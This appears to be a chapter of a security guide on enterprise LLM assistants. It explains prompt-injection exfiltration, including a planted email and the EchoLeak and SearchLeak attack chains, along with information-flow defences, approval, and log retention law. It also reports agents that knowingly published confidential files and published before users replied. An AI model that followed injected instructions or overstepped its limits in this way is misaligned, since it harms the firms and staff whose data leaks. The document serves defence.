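Suppose a stranger sends the manager an email that looks like a supplier's enquiry but includes a request for the assistant to forward recent messages. The next day, the manager asks the assistant to plan cover for Daniel and check the inbox for anything clients need. The search fetches the stranger's email, the list of Daniel's accounts, and an email in which Daniel told the manager about his operation. The manager is allowed to read all three. If the model follows the stranger's request, it sends the messages from the manager's own account, and the mail server treats them like any other email from that account. The data then leaves the firm even though every permission check gave the correct result.

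The confused deputy in the previous section had wider permissions than the person asking, so the firm could fix it by limiting it to the user's permissions. Here the assistant already has the same permissions as the manager, and the attacker uses them. Least privilege still limits the loss, because the attacker cannot reach HR files that the manager cannot open, but it helps much less when the victim is an HR officer who can open them.

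A model reads its whole context as one text, and nothing in that text reliably separates the firm's instructions from a stranger's. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) contrasts this underlying weakness with SQL injection, an older attack in which hostile input becomes part of a database command. Programmers can stop SQL injection by checking input against a fixed format, but an email has no fixed format to check.

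### Three conditions for theft

To steal data this way, an attacker needs an assistant that can read private data, that also reads text the attacker can write, and that has some way to send data out. The threat model of Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, contains the same elements. Their attacker can tamper with what tools fetch from untrusted sources and can observe the effects of some tool calls. Removing any one condition breaks the chain:

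| Condition | In the example | How the firm can remove it | What the firm loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Account lists, Daniel's email | Give the assistant that reads outside email no access to internal records | Replies to clients that draw on their account history |
| Untrusted text | Emails from outside, web pages | Let the assistant search only documents that staff wrote | Summaries of client emails |
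| A way out | Sent email, web searches, links and images in answers | Block every route out of the firm | Automatic sending, so staff copy and send by hand |

Stopping an assistant from sending data out prevents theft but not every harm. A hostile email could still make the assistant report the wrong date for a client visit, or delete calendar entries if it has permission to do so.

The three conditions also have to hold in the same session. The firm could use separate assistants for outside email and internal records, with neither able to read the other's data. This is cheap and easy to audit, but the cover plan needs both kinds of data. Many firms end up with all three conditions in one product because of tasks like this.

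### EchoLeak and SearchLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Researchers at Aim Security found EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Copilot, in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. An outsider could send an employee one email, and if Copilot later fetched it while answering a question, the answer could carry internal data out of the organisation. The employee did not have to click on anything.

Reddy and Gujral's case study describes three safeguards that should have prevented this. A classifier screened incoming text for injection attempts, which were expected to look different from ordinary business writing, but the attacker's email read like a normal request to a colleague. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise every link format. A browser rule allowed the answer to load content only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft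 service that would pass requests on to unapproved ones.

The boundary between outside email and internal files failed first, because Copilot placed both in one context. The list of approved addresses failed last. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not need to act, and published an advisory in June. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

In June 2026 the security company Varonis reported a second chain of flaws, this one in Copilot's enterprise search. According to *SearchLeak* (2026), an employee had to click one link to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot treated text in the link as the employee's own request and searched the mailbox, calendar and shared files with that employee's permissions.

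In SearchLeak, Microsoft's safeguard, which made active content in answers harmless, ran only after an answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as the model wrote it, so the data had left before the safeguard started. The list of approved addresses also failed, much as it had in EchoLeak, because it included a Microsoft search service that fetched outside addresses on request. Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical and has fixed it. Varonis reports no theft by attackers.

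Both flaws leaked data through the displayed answer. An administrator listing the tools through which Copilot can send data might well omit the display, since showing text to an employee does not look like sending anything. Varonis advises organisations to check their list of approved addresses for services that fetch any address a user supplies, and to sanitise answers when they are displayed.

SearchLeak also shows that hostile text can arrive in the prompt itself. A firm that treated emails and web pages as untrusted, but assumed that employees had written everything in the search box, would have trusted the attacker's text.

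### Detecting bad text or limiting what it can do

Firms usually start by trying to detect or resist hostile text. They can scan incoming text with a classifier, mark outside passages to show the model their source, or rent a model trained to ignore instructions in documents. These measures are easy to add and rarely disrupt ordinary work, but they sometimes fail, and attackers can keep trying. If a classifier catches 99% of hostile emails and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Detectors do even worse against adaptive attackers, who change each attempt based on how the defence responded to earlier ones.

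An organisation can instead assume that the model will sometimes follow hostile text and limit what it can then do, which is closer to secure by design than trying to detect attacks. Willison (2025) summarises *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a paper by 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft. Its patterns deliberately stop an agent from solving arbitrary tasks, in return for protection that does not depend on recognising an attack.

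A firm can use both, so that the detector stops some attacks and the restrictions limit the damage from those it misses. EchoLeak shows the danger of relying on the detector, since only once it had failed did the gaps in the link filter and the list of approved addresses matter.

### Information-flow control, step by step

Information-flow control, an idea from the 1970s, labels data and blocks it from moving anywhere its label does not allow. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft apply it to LLM agents in a system called Fides. Ordinary software keeps the labels and checks the rules, so text that misleads the model cannot change them.

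Suppose the manager asks the assistant to plan cover for Daniel's visits from recent emails and put the plan in the sales team's calendar. The software first gives every item a label with two parts, one for whether the firm trusts the source and one for who may read the item:

| Item | Trusted source? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's request | Yes | Sales team |
| List of Daniel's accounts | Yes | Sales team |
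| Daniel's email to the manager about his operation | Yes | Daniel and the manager |
| A client's email about next week's visit | No | The client and the manager |

An email's readers are its sender and recipients, as in Costa and colleagues' tests. The example firm chose to trust email from its own staff, which would be a mistake if an attacker controlled an employee's account.

The labels then spread. When the model produces new text z from inputs x and y, the software calculates

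label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

where ⊔, called the join, produces a label at least as strict as both inputs. For readers, it keeps only the people who appear in both lists. For trust, one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. A plan based on the account list and Daniel's email is readable only by Daniel and the manager. Once the model also reads the client's email, only the manager may read the plan, and it becomes untrusted. This happens even if the plan never mentions the operation, because the software cannot tell which inputs influenced the model's wording.

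Finally, the software applies two rules at each exit. The trusted-action rule allows a tool call with real consequences only if no untrusted text influenced it. The permitted-flow rule allows data to go only to people who may read it. If a stranger's email causes the model to try to send the plan to an outside address, the call breaks both rules, so the software blocks it. Both rules allow the software to show the plan to the manager.

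Putting the plan in the team calendar also breaks both rules. If the plan gives the reason for Daniel's absence, the refusal prevents the leak described in the first section, which involves no attacker. If the plan contains only dates and client names, the refusal is a false alarm, and the manager has to copy the plan by hand.

Fides reduces false alarms by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. It stores the client's email in a variable, a named container that the planning model can pass to a tool without reading its contents. When the planning model needs the date of the visit, it uses a second model, which has no tools, to extract the date into another variable. The planning model's context remains trusted, so hostile text in the email cannot influence which tools the planning model calls.

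Some tasks require the planning model to know what an email contains. If the manager says "offer the client another slot if they have asked to move the visit", the model cannot choose its next step without knowing whether the client has asked. Fides can restrict the second model to answering yes or no. A hostile email could still produce the wrong answer, but a single yes or no is too short to carry an instruction.

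A firm still has to decide whether an action must satisfy both rules or only one. If it requires both, the software blocks the calendar entry, because the visit date came from an email that only the client and the manager may read. If it accepts either, the entry goes through, because a trusted request from the manager led to it. Accepting either rule stops strangers from directing the assistant, but it would not stop the assistant from mistakenly copying Daniel's email about his operation into the calendar while its context was still trusted.

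### CaMeL and Fides

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model turns the user's request into a short program before seeing any untrusted data. An interpreter runs that program, while a second model extracts values from emails and web pages. The interpreter tags each value and checks a policy, written as a small program, before every tool call.

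An injected instruction therefore cannot add a step to the program, though it can still change a value. If the manager asks the assistant to send the rota to the address in the latest email, a stranger could supply their own address without altering the program. To prevent this, the policy can use the tags to refuse a recipient that came from an untrusted source.

CaMeL's plan cannot change in response to what the tools return, whereas the planning model in Fides may open a variable and accept tighter restrictions for the rest of the task. This makes Fides more flexible, but once the model opens a hostile email, only the rules stop it from following the instructions in it.

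Costa and colleagues demonstrated this on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. Using GPT-4o, an unprotected agent carried out 152 injected tasks. A defence in which a model removes unneeded tools at the start allowed 20, and Fides with its rules off allowed 21. With the rules on, no attack succeeded, although the benchmark's scoring counted a few blocked or harmless actions as successes.

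The result is impressive, but the researchers had labelled as untrusted every field that any attack in the benchmark used. A real firm has no such list, and the same rules would let through an attack that used a field the firm wrongly trusted.

The protection was expensive in lost usefulness. These are the shares of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking:

| Setting | No protection | Ordinary agent with the rules | Fides with the rules |
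|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that Fides completed 8 percentage points more tasks on average than an ordinary agent under the same rules. A firm deciding whether to adopt Fides at all would compare it with an agent that has no protection, and on that comparison the average falls from 84% of tasks completed to 50%.

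Some of that loss comes from the model and some from the rules. GPT-4o often confused variable names or opened data it did not need. The more capable o1 made these mistakes less often, which raised the advantage over an ordinary agent to 16 points. But whichever model is used, the rules block tasks such as paying a bill according to the instructions in a file, because untrusted text would then decide where money goes. Tasks whose steps depend on what the data contains made up 44% of the banking set and 43% of the Slack set, but only 5% of the office set. An assistant that mostly searches, summarises and drafts, like the example firm's, therefore stands to lose less.

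Tallam and Miller (2025) report in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a response from the start-up SentinelAI, that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks. That figure comes from a different set-up, so it does not show that CaMeL is more useful than Fides. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) finds that CaMeL is much more secure than tool filtering, marking outside text, or repeating the user's request after each tool result, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks. According to the paper, this drop should shrink as models get better at planning. Since all the models in the Fides tests are now old, the losses in the table are probably larger than a firm would see today.

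Tallam and Miller also list practical drawbacks. CaMeL roughly doubles the number of model calls, and they estimate that checking ten emails could take more than ten seconds at GPT-4's speeds. A firm with hundreds of tools also needs a policy for each one and has to keep those policies consistent. Many of these policies will resemble the access rules the firm already maintains for its documents.

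### What flow control misses

Fides tracks data that moves directly from one place to another, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's behaviour. Suppose the assistant searches an outside staffing site only when somebody in sales is on long-term sick leave. The search text may be harmless, but the site can infer from its arrival that somebody is ill. Tallam and Miller describe similar leaks in CaMeL through error messages, timing and the number of times a program repeats a step. Stopping all such signals would mean forbidding almost any outside call after the agent has read something private, which Costa and colleagues judged too restrictive.

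Flow control also allows some attacks on the content of an answer. A hostile email can make the second model write a false or empty summary, and the rules permit this because no data goes anywhere it should not.

Fides applies its rules before tool calls, and its standard version assumes that the answer to the user is harmless. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, data escaped through that answer. An organisation buying an assistant therefore has to treat the display as a route by which data can leak, and apply the permitted-flow rule to any address that the answer could cause a browser to load.

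CaMeL and Fides also rely on the user's message and the tools themselves being trustworthy. SearchLeak broke the first assumption. The second is doubtful for tools from strangers, which many agents now connect to through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for plugging tools into models. *資安研究曝 AI Agent 執勤漏洞 近九成測試恐洩露機密* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports that the security company OX Security examined more than 540,000 pieces of software and add-ons. Of the protocol servers that the scan flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injections or poisoned tool descriptions, but this figure does not measure how common such tools are overall.

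Even so, *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in LLM agents, recommends information-flow control to anyone who can adopt only one advanced mechanism. In its comparison, only information-flow control covers inferences drawn across a session as well as leaks from combining pieces of data. Labels that merely list permitted readers provide only part of this protection. If the whole sales team may read both Daniel's absence dates and an expense claim for a taxi to a clinic, the team may also read the combined text, although the two items together reveal something that neither does alone.

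### Leaks with no attacker

An agent that can publish or send data may leak it while doing what someone asked. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reported such leaks at more than 300 organisations. The screenshots included customer billing records.

*Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026) explains how coding agents leaked screenshots after developers asked them to show a change before and after. GitHub's command-line tool could not attach pictures to a private discussion of the change, so the agents created public repositories, uploaded the screenshots there and linked to them. The security company Glow, which found the images, reported that 93% of the cases were under employees' personal usernames, where checks of the company's own account would miss them. Scanners for leaked passwords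 did not help either, because they read only text.

An injection detector would not have stopped this, because there was no injection to detect. The permitted-flow rule would have stopped it if the firm had labelled its internal screens and treated a new public repository as an exit open to everyone. A list of approved addresses would probably have failed, as it did in the Copilot cases, because developers need GitHub, which hosts both private and public pages.

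A November 2026 test by the data security company Cyberhaven suggests that agents make such choices often. In a simulated marketing department, researchers asked agents to prepare and publish a report on six months of product performance. They gave the agents internal documents marked as confidential, including board papers and customer data. According to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026), the agents made confidential information public in 87 of 100 runs. 商傳媒 reports that the prompt explicitly asked for confidentiality and that the models were DeepSeek, Claude, Kimi K3, Qwen and GPT-6.1.

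The three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, disclosed confidential information in 57 of 60 runs. Claude and GPT-6.1 did so in 30 of 40, a lower but still unsafe rate. In 16 of the open-weight runs, the agent made whole confidential files public. In other runs, facts from the files appeared in the new report, where a control that only tracks known files would miss them. Agents often recognised that the material was confidential and published it anyway.

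The vendor Cyberhaven had a commercial reason to run this study. It launched a product for securing agents on 5 November, although it did not include that product in the test (Cyberhaven, 2026). The study also covers only one task in one simulated company, and the task made the mistake easy by putting board papers next to a publishing tool. Software classified the outcomes, and people reviewed 29 runs. They confirmed a disclosure in every one but classified three differently from the software. The 87% is therefore good evidence that agents in this position leak, but it is not a reliable estimate of how often agents leak in general.

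Leaks are also common in other tests without attackers, but the findings differ on how much the choice of model matters. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) tried three agents on 12 realistic tasks, such as customer support and office work, and none was fully correct and fully safe throughout. LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026) reports violation rates of up to 51% in another study and concludes that more capable models leak more. The Agent CI Bench results from UKP Lab, a German research group, fit that conclusion less well. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model rated both capable and careful. GPT-5.4 also leaked relatively little, but mainly because it refused 41.9% of the requests.

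The example firm would benefit more from separating permission to read from permission to publish than from a more careful model. An agent that writes the public sales report needs the published figures but no board papers. If it must use a restricted document, the permitted-flow rule should hold back the report until someone with authority over that document approves publication. The firm needs the strict version of the rule here. Every document in Cyberhaven's set-up was internal, so a firm that trusted its own documents and accepted actions that met either rule would have let the agent publish.

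### Approval by a person

Many agents already ask before they act. GitHub Copilot in a code editor, for example, reads files on its own but asks the user to approve other tool calls (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*). Approval can catch mistakes that no label covers, such as an email to the wrong client when two share a name, or a plan based on a misread date.

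Asking the user works badly when the model decides what to ask. In 69 of the 87 Cyberhaven runs with a disclosure, the agent never raised the confidential material with the user before it became public. In 54 of them, the agent published before the user had replied. The simulated user told agents to use their own judgement, so the test shows little about how well an attentive person would have done. But an attentive person could not have objected to material the agent never mentioned, or to a report already online.

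The software around the model should therefore request approval, hold the action until somebody answers, and show the exact text and recipients instead of the model's description of them. In Prudentia, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues built on Fides, rules determine when a call needs approval, so an attacker cannot persuade the model to skip the request. The researchers leave the design of the approval screen to future work and warn that an attacker may still try to manipulate what the person sees on it.

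Frequent approval requests also lead to what Kolluri and colleagues call confirmation fatigue, in which users approve without looking. They argue that flow control deserves credit for reducing the number of requests, since only calls that break a rule need approval. On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed an average of 48.2 approvals across the tasks it completed. Adding the rules reduced that to 32.4, and Fides needed 18.8. The share of tasks completed without any approval was 24.3% for the ordinary agent, 50.1% for Fides and 59.1% for Prudentia.

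This makes the loss of usefulness in the earlier table look less damaging, because the "unprotected" agent in such comparisons acts without asking anyone, which few firms would allow. But no people took part in these tests. The count assumes that a person approves every legitimate action and stops every injected one, so it measures how often the agent interrupts, not whether the interruptions prevent injected actions.

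Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a document instead of approving each action that follows from it. If a colleague emails a manager a list of ten jobs, the manager can endorse the email once and avoid ten separate requests. But if the manager misses a hostile line near the end of the email, that one endorsement also approves whatever the agent does because of that line.

Tallam and Miller suggest matching the checks on an action to the harm it could do. In their scheme, reading open data needs only a basic check, changing something in the user's own workspace needs a quick confirmation if untrusted data is involved, and anything irreversible or externally visible needs full checks and stronger approval. At the example firm, moving a calendar entry would fall in the middle group and emailing a client in the last.

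The approver also has to be able to judge the content. The sales manager can see that a one-line search for temporary staff mentions surgery, but cannot be expected to recognise one unpublished board figure in a 40-page report, and may not have the authority to release it. The firm does better to use approval for short messages that a person can read in full. For long documents, it does better to keep the board papers out of the agent's reach.

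## Logging, retention and deletion of prompts and answers

Some leaks will get past the controls on documents and actions, and the firm then has to work out what happened. If the reason for Daniel's absence appears in the sales team's shared calendar, the manager may have typed it into the prompt, the search may have fetched the doctor's letter, or a colleague may have added it by hand. The firm can tell which of these happened only if its software kept records at the time, and those records may also contain the diagnosis.

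### What each kind of record shows

An LLM system can keep event data, content and agent action traces. Event data show who used the assistant, when, which documents it fetched and whether the permission check allowed each one. Content is the text of prompts and answers, and sometimes of the passages the model read. An agent action trace lists the tool calls in order, with what the agent sent and received.

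| Record | What it can establish about the calendar leak | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Event data | The assistant fetched the doctor's letter for the sales manager at 9:14, and the permission check allowed it | Whether the diagnosis reached the answer |
| Content | The manager typed "having his knee done", and the answer repeated it | Whether the diagnosis went anywhere else |
| Agent action trace | The agent wrote the full plan to the shared calendar at 9:15, using the manager's account | Who read the calendar entry |

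After a leak, the firm usually needs the event data first, because they show how far the leak could have reached. If a fault let the sales team search HR files, one query over the event data lists every HR passage that the assistant fetched for an account outside HR, without anyone reading the prompts. Speed matters because Article 33 of the GDPR generally gives a controller 72 hours to report a breach that puts people at risk, including the approximate number affected if possible. The firm needs the text of prompts and answers for narrower questions, such as whether an answer gave Daniel's diagnosis or only his return date.

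Sure (2026), in *AGL-1*, a conceptual model of how firms can govern AI systems, sets a minimum for each search: the query, the identity of the user or agent, the permission decision, the ID and version of each source, and a reason for allowing, denying or redacting it. An assistant that also acts needs a few more fields:

| Field | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Request ID and time | Links the prompt, search, tool calls and answer |
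| User, and every agent that acted for them | Shows whose permissions the system used |
| ID and version of each document | Identifies the text the model read, even if somebody edited the file later |
| Permission decision and reason | Distinguishes a wrong label from a check that never ran |
| Version of the model and its standing instructions | Lets engineers repeat the request |
| Tool, destination and approver | Shows what left the firm and who agreed to it |
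| Readers of the answer | Covers group chats and shared calendars |

The search query on Sure's list is content, because the assistant writes it from the manager's prompt. If the event log contains "Daniel knee operation return date", everyone who can read event data can read about Daniel's operation. The firm can store the query with the prompts and put only the request ID in the event record.

The list of agents matters when several share a job. If a coordinating agent asks a scheduling agent to write a calendar entry, a record that names only the scheduling agent's service account does not show which person the agents were acting for. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They argue that a firm should be able to trace every consequential action to a person and check it against what that person delegated.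 They found few documented deployments that do this reliably from end to end.

A firm should also record its own decisions about the system. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines an audit trail as including approvals, waivers and the names of owners as well as technical events. If somebody agreed in March to index a shared HR folder, the cause of a leak in June may appear only in the record of that approval, and not in the assistant's logs. These records contain little personal data, so the firm can keep them for years with almost no harm to privacy.

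### A missing entry in Copilot's audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot normally adds an entry to a customer's audit log when it uses a file to answer a question. In August 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, reported that the log did not record this access if an employee asked Copilot to summarise a file and not link to it. Korman found the problem by accident, and an employee could have triggered it unintentionally. According to Korman, another researcher, Michael Bargury, had found it about a year earlier.

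Microsoft fixed the fault that month but told Korman it did not plan to notify customers. An organisation that had searched its logs after a suspected theft would therefore have had no reason to doubt them. A log with unnoticed gaps is more dangerous than no log, because an investigator is likely to treat a missing entry as evidence that nobody opened the file.

The log should record every document fetched for the model, whatever form the answer takes. The software that fetches a document can write the log entry before it passes any text to the model, and withhold the text if the entry can't be written. The example firm can check this with the fake doctor's letter it made for its other tests. A tester with permission to read the letter asks for a summary in several ways, including one with no link, and then searches the event log for the letter's ID.

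### Every stored prompt is something else to leak

Security teams have good reason to want full records, because a single prompt from somebody extracting data may look ordinary, and the attack may show only in the sequence. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends one combined stream of records from the model and its interfaces, with alerts for suspicious patterns. One alert goes off when successive queries have almost the same meaning, with a similarity above 0.99 between their numerical representations. Another looks for prompts that differ by only a few characters. Software has to read the queries to detect either pattern. A third alert looks for users who repeatedly stop just short of a usage limit.

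For data minimisation, each stored prompt is another copy of whatever the employee typed. The amount grows quickly in the example firm. If its 2,000 staff each send 15 prompts a day, the assistant handles 30,000 a day, or 7.5 million over 250 working days. The number in storage at any moment depends on how long the firm keeps them:

| Retention of content | Working days | Prompts in storage |
|---|---|---|
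| One year | 250 | 7,500,000 |
| Six months | 125 | 3,750,000 |
| One month | 21 | 630,000 |
| One week | 5 | 150,000 |

Cutting retention from a year to a month removes about 92% of the stored prompts. If we assume for illustration that one prompt in a thousand mentions somebody's health, the store holds 630 such prompts instead of 7,500. If the model's whole context is logged, with five retrieved passages per prompt, a year's log would hold 37.5 million copies of passages from HR, sales and email records. Logging document IDs instead works equally well for most investigations, because the investigator can look up the originals.

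Short retention limits what an intruder can copy at one time, but it protects less against one who stays. Someone who copies the one-month store and then reads each new prompt for 60 working days collects 81 working days' worth, about 2.4 million prompts. Short retention also limits the firm's own investigations. If a client complains in June about a leak in March, the firm will already have deleted the prompts it needs to investigate.

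A log store can also leak without any attack on the AI service. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chat histories, secret keys and details of internal systems. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it. Wiz's chief technology officer said the database was so easy to find that others had probably found it too.

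The log entries went back only about three weeks, to 6 January, so a one-month retention limit would not have deleted any of them. The store was harmful because it needed no password and held chat text alongside keys that could have opened other systems.

### Separate stores and short content retention

Treating event data and content differently removes most of the conflict between security and minimisation. The example firm could keep event data for a year in one store and content for 21 working days in another, linked only by the request ID. Different people would have access to each store. The engineer from the first section, who was investigating a slow response, needs the time taken by each step and the number of passages fetched, and can find both in the event data without reading a doctor's letter.

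The software should redact content before writing it to disk. If it redacts later, the original may already be in a backup or with an outside monitoring company. The detectors described in the section on data minimisation miss some personal details, so redacted logs still need protection. Error reports also need redaction and protection, since software often copies the whole failed request into them.

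Staff should need a reason to read logged prompts and answers. The firm can require a case number and a second person's approval, limit access to the requests in that case, and log every record opened. These controls also deter staff from reading colleagues' prompts out of curiosity, which encrypting the store does not, because those staff usually have a valid key.

Surapani and colleagues recommend similar measures for agent traces, including tamper-resistant storage, encryption of individual fields, access for a stated purpose and limits on retention. They warn that a complete trace is itself a valuable target. In the calendar leak, the firm could encrypt the text of the entry and leave the tool's name, the time and the destination readable. An analyst could then count how often the agent writes to shared calendars without seeing what it wrote.

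Tamper resistance seems to conflict with deletion, because a log that nobody can alter is also one from which nobody can remove a diagnosis. A common way to detect changes is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a piece of data and that changes if the data change. Each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is record number i, hᵢ is its hash and H is the hash function. If somebody edits record 100, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. To allow deletion, the firm can put the event records in the chain and keep the prompts and answers outside it. Each event record contains only a fingerprint of its prompt and answer, so the firm can delete the text after 21 days and still verify the chain.

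The fingerprint is still useful after the text is deleted. If a document surfaces in June, the firm can calculate its fingerprint and compare it with that of an answer from March, though a single changed word would prevent a match. The calculation should include a secret key, because otherwise anyone who obtained the event log could guess short prompts and test each guess.

Detection software doesn't need a long archive, because it can compare each query with the user's recent ones as it arrives, store any alert and discard the rest. When it raises an alert, it copies the relevant prompts to an incident store before the 21 days run out. Without a long archive, the firm can't search old prompts for an attack that nobody had thought of at the time. It has to decide whether being able to do so justifies keeping 7.5 million prompts, and for an office assistant the case is weak.

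*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns several of these choices into questions for developers, such as whether the system logs only metadata or the full text, whether anything alerts the firm to attempts to tamper with the log, and whether investigators search by metadata or by content. The last question is easy to overlook, but a tool that indexes the full text of stored prompts lets its user search for "operation" and get a list of colleagues whose prompts contain the word.

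### The AI Act's logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these include stand-alone systems for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The class also covers AI in some products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

An assistant that plans sales cover is probably not high-risk under the Act, but the version for promotion panels, described in the section on access control, probably is, because the Act's employment category includes systems intended to inform promotion decisions. The firm protects absence records by giving the panel its own assistant, but this also makes the high-risk purpose explicit.

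The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor it in use. The AI Act sets a minimum list of fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Article 12 does not require anyone to store prompts.

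Article 19 covers the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a copy of the text from the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system. Both articles make an exception where other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

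The duty in Article 26(6) covers all logs the system generates automatically. If the firm buys a promotion tool that automatically logs every prompt, it cannot delete the prompts after 21 days without arguing that data protection law requires the earlier deletion, and the article has no rule for settling such a dispute. A product that automatically logs only event data avoids this problem, so the firm should check what a product logs before buying it.

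These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act, moved their start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028. The amendment cites late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as the reasons.

Systems already in use before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A firm that launches an LLM-based promotion tool in 2027 to avoid the logging duties could not rely on staying exempt, because providers often retire models, and replacing the underlying model could count as a significant change.

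### Logs as staff monitoring

A prompt log also records how 2,000 people work. It can show what an employee doesn't know, or that they asked how to report harassment or drafted a resignation letter. Even event data show when people start work and how long they pause. A manager could find out in a minute which of two account managers relies more on the assistant.

European law limits such use. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a sales engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a work account and dismissed him. The Court found that Romania had violated his right to private life, because its courts had not properly checked whether he had received advance notice of the monitoring, how intrusive it was, whether the employer had a good enough reason and whether a milder method would have worked.

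The GDPR also requires the firm to tell staff what it logs and why, and lets EU countries add rules for employment. In Germany, for example, a works council has a legal say over technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Under Article 26(7) of the AI Act, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at work. This duty starts on the same later dates as the duty to keep logs.

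The firm therefore needs a written purpose for its logs, such as investigating leaks and faults, and a rule that managers may not search them to judge performance. Managers who want to know whether the assistant is popular can see usage totals per department, as long as the departments are large enough to hide individuals.

Software that reads the logs can cause the same problem. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) reviews 145 papers on using language models to analyse computer logs, for example to detect unusual behaviour, and lists privacy among the risks. If the firm sends its prompt log to a rented model for analysis, it gives the provider another copy. If it uses the model to rate employees, the rating system could be high-risk under the AI Act, because the Act's employment category covers monitoring and evaluating workers' performance.

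### What the vendor keeps

The firm's retention limit does not bind its model provider. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares providers' terms, reports that OpenAI by default logs all use of its API, the service through which other companies' software calls its models. OpenAI keeps these logs, which contain prompts and responses, for 30 days unless the law requires longer. Thirty calendar days is about 21 working days, so a firm that limits its own store to 630,000 prompts has a second store of about the same size at the provider. The provider's copy may also reveal more, because each request includes the passages the firm retrieved.

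Customers can ask OpenAI not to keep their prompts and answers, an option called zero data retention, but they need approval and must accept extra contract terms. *Beyond Training* found that Google's Vertex AI service could record too little. In May 2026 it always recorded administrators' changes, but it recorded access to data only if the customer had switched that on for each project. A customer who had never changed the setting would have no record of data access to consult after a leak.

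"Zero retention" also covers less than it seems to. *Zero Data Retention in LLM-based Enterprise AI Assistants* (2025) explains that Salesforce has agreements under which model providers do not store customers' data or train on them. But Salesforce's own audit trail includes the original prompt, the version with sensitive details masked, and the answer before and after Salesforce restores those details. Salesforce keeps this record for 30 days in the customer's part of its cloud. That may be a sensible design, since the customer controls the record, but an HR manager who hears "zero retention" could easily think that nobody stores the prompts.

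A firm that runs a model on its own servers can decide for itself whether to log prompts, but it has to protect any it stores.

In 2025, the exception that allows longer retention when the law requires it affected OpenAI's customers. The New York Times and other publishers had sued the company over copyright and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had written. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June.

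According to OpenAI, the order affected ChatGPT's consumer and Team versions and ordinary API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with zero data retention, for whom no such logs existed. In October the court approved an agreement between the two sides that released OpenAI from the general duty to preserve new logs after 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, along with logs from certain accounts that the publishers had identified. In a separate dispute, Wang ordered OpenAI in November to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

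If the example firm had been an ordinary API customer at the time, logs of about 3 million requests would have accumulated under the order over roughly 99 working days, instead of the usual 630,000, even though neither the firm nor Daniel had any part in the lawsuit. An approved zero-retention agreement would have prevented this, but a contract with a 30-day limit would not have.

### Deletion from a search index

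Suppose HR finds that the assistant has indexed Daniel's doctor's letter by mistake, and Daniel asks the firm to erase it. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure in many such cases. The firm deletes the letter's passages through the database's normal interface, and a search for them then returns nothing.

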